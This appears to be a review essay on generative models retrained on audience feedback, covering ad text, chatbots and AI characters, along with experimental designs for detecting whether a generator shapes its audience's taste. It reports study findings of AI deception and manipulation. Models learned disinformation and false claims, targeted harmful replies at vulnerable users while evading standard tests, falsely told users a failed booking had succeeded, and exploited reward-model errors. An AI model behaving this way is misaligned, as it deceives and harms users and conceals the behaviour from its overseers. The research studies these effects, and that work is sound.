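A tool in Meta's advertising software rewrites an advertiser's text in several ways and lets the advertiser choose which versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to suggest text people would click on.

The training signal came from a reward model. Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts with the same image, title and target audience. Jiang and colleagues collected about 7 million pairs of these texts and marked the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better one. The reward model scores each text and converts the scores into chances of winning with the rule that Ferbach and colleagues used for people's picks, here applied to two texts at a sharpness of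 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as probable as possible. On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to raise the generator's score, with KL and length penalties. After a certain number of steps, the score kept rising but the text became irrelevant or repetitive. They therefore kept an earlier version, chosen using a second reward model and a small human comparison.

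For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate good advertisements. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their text, but they did not create more advertisements. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often, so part of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from.

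This is not yet a closed loop, because the reward model was trained only on texts written by people, not on AdLlama's own advertisements. In terms of performative prediction, this data came from the distribution that human copywriters had induced, and it stayed fixed while the generator changed. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as equivalent to a single round of offline reinforcement learning, and suggest feeding the results of generated advertisements back into training as a next step.

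Alibaba's CTOP trains a model to write product titles using the results of live tests of model-written titles. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe it in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*. In their first attempt, they collected 50,000 pairs in which a generated title had beaten the human-written one, and trained a model to prefer the winners. In a new live test, that model's titles beat the human ones only 42.1% of the time.

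Chen and colleagues blame noise, since most products get few views in a two-week test. A title with a click rate of 3% and 100 views will receive about 3 clicks, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A title that is 10% better would receive only 0.3 more clicks on average, so at this level of traffic many titles win by chance. Models trained on pairs with at most 100 views picked the better title in a separate test 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for models trained on pairs with more than 500 views.

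They made two changes. To get better candidates, they had the model imitate successful titles for similar products, which gave five varied titles for each of 200,000 products. To reduce noise, they ran each test in two identical groups of shoppers and halved a pair's weight in training if the generated title did not win in both. They also gave more weight to pairs with larger gains in click-through.

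The new model won 60.2% of its comparisons with human titles. A model trained on the same data without the weights won 56.0%, so most of the improvement over the first attempt probably came from the better candidates and from having ten times as many pairs. Since Alibaba deployed the system in late 2024, click-through has been 1.11% higher than with human titles, compared with a gain of 4.76% in the two-week test. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could equally be due to a different mix of products or to shoppers getting used to the new style.

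CTOP completes one turn of the loop, because its next version was trained on responses to generated titles. Every training pair included the human title as the baseline, so the comparison always involved text from outside the loop. The loop may also continue without retraining. The model imitates titles from a library that includes past successes from the platform, so if Alibaba adds generated titles to that library, they will shape later output.

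Later advertising systems also train on live results. *Interactor* (2026) describes a system that writes search advertisements and whose reward includes a click predictor trained on user logs. *RELATE* (2026) combines conversion rate with quality and diversity.

### Simulated audiences that reward deception

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for side effects of training a model to win over an audience. Their models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay true to the source material. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing versions. Twenty people, each simulated by GPT-4o-mini from a short biography, then chose the version they preferred.

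*Rejection fine-tuning*, the simpler of two training methods, trains the model on whichever version the majority chose. This is one round of the picking and copying loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed. The other method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

El and Zou trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and tested them on 1,024 new items per task. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives some of the results for text feedback.

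| Task and harm | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
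| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Both increased in both models. Of the ten combinations of model and harm, only Llama's disinformation on social media decreased.

The relative increases sound more dramatic than the changes in counts. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation, for example, was from about 9 flagged pitches to 13. "Disinformation" here means any figure that does not appear in the source, such as a post that gives a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article gives it as at least 78. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3 is the number of percentage points by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50%, not a measure of sales,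 and misrepresentation rose by 5.7% with the method that produced it.

The harms also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism again increased, by 19% on average, as did misrepresentation, by 18%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

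They also asked 38 people to compare pitches Llama wrote before and after training. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the 55.9% rate among simulated customers. This is good evidence that what the model learned from simulated people also appeals to real ones, at least in a single choice where nobody has to buy anything.

The simulated people stayed the same throughout, so the entire gain came from what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, and none from steering. The models learned, in part, to make false claims, so a generator can deceive its audience without changing the audience's taste. The simulated audience also never found out that it had been deceived. A real customer who receives a phone case made of the wrong material may distrust the next pitch, and El and Zou note that real users might penalize fabrications. Training on real buyers'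 responses over a longer period could therefore discourage some of the lies that this experiment rewarded.

### Singling out vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a chatbot talked to simulated users, who gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the next version of the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process for several rounds. Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval.

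Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from information about the user and gave the harmful replies mainly to them, while still treating almost everyone else appropriately.

A small group is enough because the total reward is a sum over users. If a model can tell two groups apart, its replies to one don't affect the reward it gets from the other. The most rewarding reply to a gameable user is therefore the same whether such users make up 2% or 50% of the audience, and the group's size affects only how much data the model has to learn from. A small group also makes the behaviour hard to detect. If everyone uses the chatbot equally and only 2% of users receive harmful replies, at most 2% of all replies can be harmful. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference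 between this chatbot and the original.

Remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training had little effect, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings but backfired in others. In one task, the chatbot had to make a booking with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With filtering, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

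Williams and colleagues kept each simulated user's way of rating replies fixed. One setting came closer to user tampering. Users asked for advice about a risky choice, and those who took the risk gave better ratings later in the same conversation. The chatbot learned to encourage them. This matches the structure Kasirzadeh and Evans describe, because a change in the user raises later reward, but it concerns a single decision, and the researchers call the setup unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable for the longer horizon to make much difference. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow changes in what people like.

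This early work used a model with 8 billion parameters and no real users. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Meta has since described two systems that learned from real users, but neither description includes a test for this kind of targeting.

### Chatbots trained on real users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. They fitted a model to predict hearts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They then trained new versions on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts.

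In a live test, a version of the chatbot trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. If the baseline rate was near one in 1,000, the 28% gain is about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. Predicted helpfulness fell, especially at the higher weight, and the tone became more "bubbly". With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot repeatedly ended its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot had presumably learned to produce endings. This exploited the way people already used the button and did not require their preferences to change.

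*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes probably the closest published example of a full retraining loop. Meta made 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight came after the public launch in July 2024. After each release, Meta sampled users' conversations with the current version and had annotators compare possible replies. Reward models fitted to these comparisons then guided the next version.

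The users' own reactions played a smaller part because Nie and colleagues found them noisy. Predictions of whether a user would continue chatting or give a thumbs up helped select training examples, but the annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. Meta also ran week-long tests of new versions and training methods on live users, and in one case changed its reinforcement learning method because the new one produced more engagement. Training optimized only one reply at a time but took place inside this longer process of selection, a combination that concerned Krueger and colleagues. Nie and colleagues do not report whether the selection favoured versions that changed their users.

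Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them. The exception was version 12, which reduced the amount of use by 2.9% even though the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on samples of user conversations. Version 12 had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and its use of emojis had risen sharply. Meta adjusted the annotators' guidelines and the training data, and from then on treated a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement rose again with the next versions, so in this case repeated releases to real users corrected the error.

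The project also gives unusually direct evidence that the training data depended on the deployed version. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the next three batches. In another test, training on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more use per active user than training on conversations with earlier versions. Both results are consistent with a distribution map whose output changes with the model. They don't show that users' tastes changed, because the annotators were not the users, and because each conversation includes the chatbot's earlier replies, so a new version would change the data even if users stayed the same.

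### Fiction, music, images and video

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published account of a company repeatedly retraining a fiction or music generator on its audience's response. The same is true of image and video generators made for entertainment. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, since companies have little reason to reveal how they train such products.

Advertising again comes closer to training an image or video generator on audience response. Kuaishou's system for video advertisements trains on user feedback, and Chen and colleagues cite research that trained generators of advertising images with click predictors. The characters on Meta's platforms can also send pictures. In the training Nie and colleagues describe, the feedback goes to the language model, which learns when to send a picture and how to describe it, while a separate model draws it. Adding pictures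 raised engagement, but this isn't an example of an image generator learning its audience's taste.

OpenAI's video generator Sora, which had its own app, is no longer a candidate. OpenAI closed the app and website on April 26, 2026, and scheduled access by other software to end on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

The feedback loops most relevant to creative work are still the simulated ones, in which image and text generators were trained on their own selected output.

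### Did anyone's taste change?

None of these studies measured how the same people responded to the same works before and after exposure to the generator. The simulated studies could not have found a change in taste, because their simulated readers judged text the same way throughout. The live tests used real people, whose tastes could have changed, but the tests would not have detected it.

In its test of AdLlama, Meta randomly assigned advertisers, not viewers, so the same person could see advertisements from both groups on Facebook. If AdLlama's style had made people more willing to click on advertisements in general, click-through would have risen in both groups and the comparison would not have shown the change. Alibaba's test has the same limitation, since shoppers saw a mixture of generated and human-written titles.

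The chatbot tests assigned users to different versions, so a change in the users could affect the result. But each group also received different replies, so an increase in hearts or time spent could mean either that the replies were better or that users had come to like that kind of reply. Users may also change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can score better in a live test by leading people towards requests it handles well, such as by offering easier follow-up tasks. The effect can also work against a better model, because its advantages may not show until users discover what it can do.

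A series of such tests can also miss the effects of earlier versions on users' tastes. By the time Meta tested the fourteenth version of its characters, many users in both groups had probably been talking to earlier versions for months, so any such effects would appear in both groups. Nie and colleagues show that overall engagement rose over the whole period, but they caution that model updates account for only part of the rise.

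Kirk and colleagues followed the same people for weeks and found that participants' ratings of warm and cold chatbots converged, but the chatbots never learned from those ratings. The studies in which a generator learned from its audience did not track individual tastes, so they are evidence of learning and of the exploitation of existing weaknesses, not of changes in taste. Those weaknesses include trust in invented details, approval of harmful replies and the habit of ending a chat with a heart. AdLlama's 6.7% gain is what we would expect if viewers' tastes had stayed the same, but the experiment would have looked much the same if they had changed.

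## How can one tell whether a running generator follows taste or shapes it?

The average response to a generator's stories may rise because the writing improves, because readers' taste changes, or because readers who disliked the stories leave. Departures alone can produce a large rise. If a fifth of the audience rates the stories 3 and the rest rate them 5.5, the average is 5.0. When that fifth leaves, the average rises to 5.5, even though neither the stories nor any reader's taste has changed.

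### What three successive versions reveal

The cheapest method uses records that any operator who retrains already has. In Hardt's basic model, retraining without a penalty sets a work's next score to its stable signal s plus c times its current score. The signal adds the same amount every round, so it cancels out of the changes in score. Each change is c times the change before it:

c = (third score − second score) / (second score − first score).

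Suppose thrillers score 0.40, 0.52 and 0.58 in three successive versions. The changes are 0.12 and 0.06, so their ratio, c, is 0.5. The second score equals s + 0.5 × 0.40, so the stable signal s is 0.32. If retraining continues, the score will settle at 0.32/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64. Half of that is the stable signal, and the other half is feedback from the model's own score.

The operator can do this calculation before the loop settles. Hardt suggests stopping after two rounds of retraining and jumping straight to the resting point. The operator can also estimate c separately for each work whose score has moved, which would show whether comedies gain more from feedback than thrillers do. If training includes a penalty d on large scores, c and s are both 1 + d times the values calculated without it. With d = 0.5, the same three scores give c = 0.75 and s = 0.48, so an operator who forgot the penalty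 would underestimate the feedback.

Hardt's proof uses exact average responses, but real averages contain noise. If each round's measured response has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the 95% margin around a c of 0.5 is about ±0.23, so the resting point could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.84. Waiting makes the estimate worse, because the changes in score shrink as the loop settles while the noise does not. Once the score stops changing, the formula would divide by zero, so the operator would have to change a score on purpose and measure how much the response changes.

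A more serious weakness is the assumption that s and c stay the same for all three versions. Suppose there is no feedback, and a fashion for thrillers raises their signal from 0.40 to 0.52 and then to 0.58. The scores are the same as before, so the formula still gives a c of 0.5, although the true value is 0. The same scores arise if the signal stays at 0.40 while c rises from 0.30 to about 0.35. Hardt shows that changes in the signal and in the feedback each add a term to the change in score, and that one run of retraining is not enough to separate these terms without further assumptions.

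A fourth version can partly test the assumption that s and c are constant. If they are, the next score should be 0.61. A different score would refute the assumption, but 0.61 would not confirm it, because a fashion whose growth halves every round would produce the same score.

A generator's works also change from one version to the next. If version three writes better thrillers than version one, the signal rises, and the formula includes the improvement in its estimate of feedback. An operator could avoid this error by keeping some finished stories in circulation across all the versions and estimating c from those alone. Even a correct c would not measure taste, because a high score may simply move a video to a more prominent place on the page, so c can be 0.5 when nobody's taste has changed.

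### How far a firm can move its users

An experimenter who changes the system at random doesn't need to assume that tastes stand still. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner define a quantity to measure in this way. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change in its users that any action open to the firm could cause:

P = the maximum, over actions, of the average distance between each user's data now and the same user's data after the action.

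The investigator chooses which users and data to study and how to measure distance. The data might be the hours each viewer spends on one genre for a video platform, or each reader's preferred level of sensationalism for the style-dial generator. If the dial is at the stable setting of 0.3, the action with the largest effect is to set it to 1, which would eventually move taste from 0.3 to 0.65, so P is 0.35. Testing any single action gives a lower limit on P. If an experiment moved the dial only to 0.5 and taste shifted by 0.1, P would be at least 0.1.

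The investigator doesn't need to know what the firm is trying to maximize or whether it has succeeded, so P measures what a firm could do, not what it has done. A generator with a lot of power over its readers may still be following their tastes.

A very low P is more informative, because a firm that cannot move its users cannot gain much by trying. The paper proves that ordinary training on past data comes within 4L_zP of the best achievable loss after deployment, where L_z is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by 1 unit. On the style dial, this limit is about 2.7, while the gain from steering is 0.01, so the theorem is little help unless P is close to zero. A low P for each firm also doesn't protect the audience if the firms act together. In one of the paper's models, users spread evenly over many firms and each firm has little power alone, but firms that collude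 have as much power as a monopolist. Publishers who all used the same generator might have a similar effect on readers without colluding.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of power for online search without help from the search companies. They wrote a browser extension that changes a page of search results before the user sees it, usually within about 40 milliseconds. For each new search, the extension randomly picked either the normal page or one altered only by moving or hiding existing content, for instance by swapping two results or hiding the advertisements. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people whom the researchers personally recruited made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Nearly all of them were on Google.

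Moving the top result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut the rate by 27 percentage points. On searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, a one-place drop combined with advertisements and boxes reduced the result's clicks by 66%.

Whichever result was placed first got the most clicks on average, so retraining a ranker on clicks would probably have changed little in any of the orders tested. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe all of these orders as close to performatively stable. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were placed there. Without comparing successive versions of the ranker, the experiment found that position had a large effect on clicks and that which result was shown there also mattered.

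The search experiment could randomize single searches because the researchers assumed that the arrangement of results in one search doesn't affect how a person behaves in the next. That is reasonable for swaps so small that nobody in a trial round seemed to notice them. Larger changes are riskier, and an experiment on Bing in the European Commission's case against Google ended after a week because users reacted to the worse results. In a study of taste, the assumption would rule out the effect the researcher is looking for. If stories change their readers, someone who reads a story from version two of the generator today may still be affected by it when reading one from version one tomorrow. The experimenter therefore has to randomize people instead of single works, and keep each person in the same group for weeks or months.

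### An experiment that separates the explanations

In such an experiment, each person could first rate a randomly assigned half of a fixed set of stories in many styles. The experimenter would then divide people at random into three groups. One group would read stories from each new version of the generator as the operator releases it, another would read stories from only the original version, and the third wouldn't use the generator. Some months later, each person would rate the other half of the set, so that nobody rates the same story twice.

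The stories are identical and the groups were alike at the start, so if exposed and unexposed people give different final ratings, exposure caused the difference. Comparing the two exposed groups shows whether retraining added to the effect of using the generator. To find out whether the writing has improved, the experimenter can ask newcomers to compare stories from the latest version with stories from the original.

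| Why response is rising | Fixed stories, unexposed group | Fixed stories, exposed groups | Latest stories against original ones, judged by newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writing has improved | No change | No change | Latest win |
| Exposure has changed taste | No change | Ratings shift towards the generator's style | No clear winner, or original win |
| Taste has changed for outside reasons | Ratings shift | Ratings shift equally | Latest win if the generator has followed |
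| Dissatisfied readers have left | No change | No change, if the test includes those who left | No clear winner |

A generator is following taste if the unexposed group's ratings shift and the generator's style then moves the same way. It is shaping taste if the exposed groups' ratings move away from the unexposed group's and towards the generator's style. Both can happen at once, and the design estimates each separately. It doesn't show whether training favoured the change in taste. That requires Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploited tampering, which compares the generator with one trained where taste cannot change.

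The fixed set needs stories at several levels of the style in question. On the dial, exposure to stories at 0.5 moves taste from 0.3 to 0.4. Exposed readers then respond 0.03 less than unexposed readers to a story at 0.1, 0.05 more to one at 0.5 and 0.13 more to one at 0.9. These differences lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.2, twice the shift in the preferred level. If readers had only become keener on stories in general, their response to every story would have risen by the same amount.

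This design would also distinguish the two audiences that produced identical data for a generator with foresight. Exposed and unexposed readers would not differ in the audience with a fixed preference for stories at 0.5, while the audience whose taste moves would show the sloping pattern.

People in the unexposed group may still come across the generator's stories through friends or on other sites. That would make the groups more alike, so the experiment would underestimate the generator's effect on taste. With a very popular generator, it might be hard to find anyone unexposed.

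### How dropout would mislead

Suppose half of each group prefers stories at 0.1 and half prefers stories at 0.5, and nobody's taste changes. The generator's stories are sensational, so 60% of the exposed readers with mild tastes and 20% of the other exposed readers give up on it and skip the final test. The average preferred level among the remaining exposed readers is 0.37, compared with 0.30 in the unexposed group. An experimenter who compared these averages would wrongly report that exposure had changed readers' tastes.

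Comparing each reader's final ratings with their own earlier ones would reveal this mistake, because none of the remaining readers has changed. But the comparison fails when readers leave because their taste has changed. If exposure raises half the readers' ratings by 0.1 and lowers the other half's by 0.1, and those whose ratings fell leave, the remaining readers show an average rise of 0.1, although the average change across all the original readers is zero.

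The experimenter therefore has to test everyone in the original groups, including people who stopped using the generator in the first week, and may have to pay them to come back. If a tenth of the exposed group still doesn't return, the missing people's preferred levels could be anywhere between 0 and 1, which leaves the group's average uncertain by up to 0.1, as much as the whole shift on the dial.

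Persuasion research shows how to handle dropout and why a single test at the end isn't enough. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) describe recontacting people in September 2026 after an AI or a human had tried to change their views in conversation. In three of the studies, people from the AI and human groups returned at similar rates. The AI's advantage in changing attitudes also held when the researchers reweighted the data and calculated how much the missing people could have altered the result. But the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9.

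If tastes fade in a similar way, a test on the last day of exposure would mostly measure a temporary effect. Testing again after a break from the generator would show how much of the effect remains. The speed of the fade would also help estimate k, the rate at which taste on the dial with memory returns to its original level.

### How large an effect to look for

No experiment of this kind seems to exist for a creative generator, so the closest evidence on the size of the effect comes from politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used the same chatbot without the covert arguments, and the third used that unmodified chatbot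 and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each group needs about 15.7/d² people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect as large as that of the open conversation would need about 120 people per group, and one as small as that of covert argument would need about 13,600. If people's ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the earlier ratings reduces 13,600 to about 2,600. An experiment that found no effect with a few hundred readers would show only that the effect was not large.

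These results do not establish how easily taste moves. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, whereas a story exposes readers to its style on every page. The chatbot also had to oppose what people already thought. A generator that writes slightly beyond its readers' current taste gives them much less to resist, and its effects can build up for longer than eight weeks. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks would add up to about 0.22 in a year if none of it faded, though Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that much of it would. However, people may hold their tastes in fiction more firmly than their views on an economic policy they have rarely considered.

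Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. An experiment on taste that paid people to read sensational stories every day would have a similar limitation, since it would measure what the stories can do to people required to read them. Letting people use the generator as they like would show its effect in practice, but would bring back the problem of dropout.

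### The cost of changing the people one learns from

An operator also has its own reason to leave some people unexposed, because a model learns less about the wider public from people it has already changed. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a model that repeatedly retrains on one sample of people, such as an app's early users, and is then released to everyone. They prove limits on how much worse the model can do on the wider population than on the sample. The limits loosen as a larger share of the sample reacts to the model. They also loosen with every round of retraining, exponentially if the reactions are strong enough.

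In the worst case, people in the sample do what the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. A generator's early readers might come to love its style while new readers strongly dislike it. Because the operator's data comes from the early readers, it would look its best even though a launch to new readers would go badly.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German labour records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one recorded characteristic change within 14 days. The records contain no real predictions, so the researchers treat these changes as if they were reactions to a model that predicts who will stay unemployed. With 95% confidence, the model's loss on the wider population is at most 0.30 higher than its loss on the sample. For comparison, predicting 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01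 of the 0.30, and the 3% who changed account for the rest. The true gap may be far smaller, because the 0.30 limit has to hold for every possible pattern of reactions.

The altered sample is still useful for estimating how many people react. If 100 people in a sample of 1,000 change after one round, the method gives an upper bound of 11.6%, with 95% confidence, on the share of the population that reacts. If 100 change in each of four rounds, pooling the rounds lowers the bound to 10.8%. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the model fitted to the original, unaltered sample and using the later rounds only to predict how the population will react to it. That advice suits a population whose tastes would otherwise stay the same, because the original model goes out of date if tastes are changing on their own.

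An unexposed group would give the operator of a generator fresh data from people whose taste the generator has not changed. But the operator can't serve the people in that group or see how they react to the latest version. One compromise is to delay access by a few weeks for a random 5% of new users each month, which keeps renewing the group while withholding the generator from few people. The operator could then detect only the changes in taste that happen within those few weeks, however, and in the models slower changes may end up larger.
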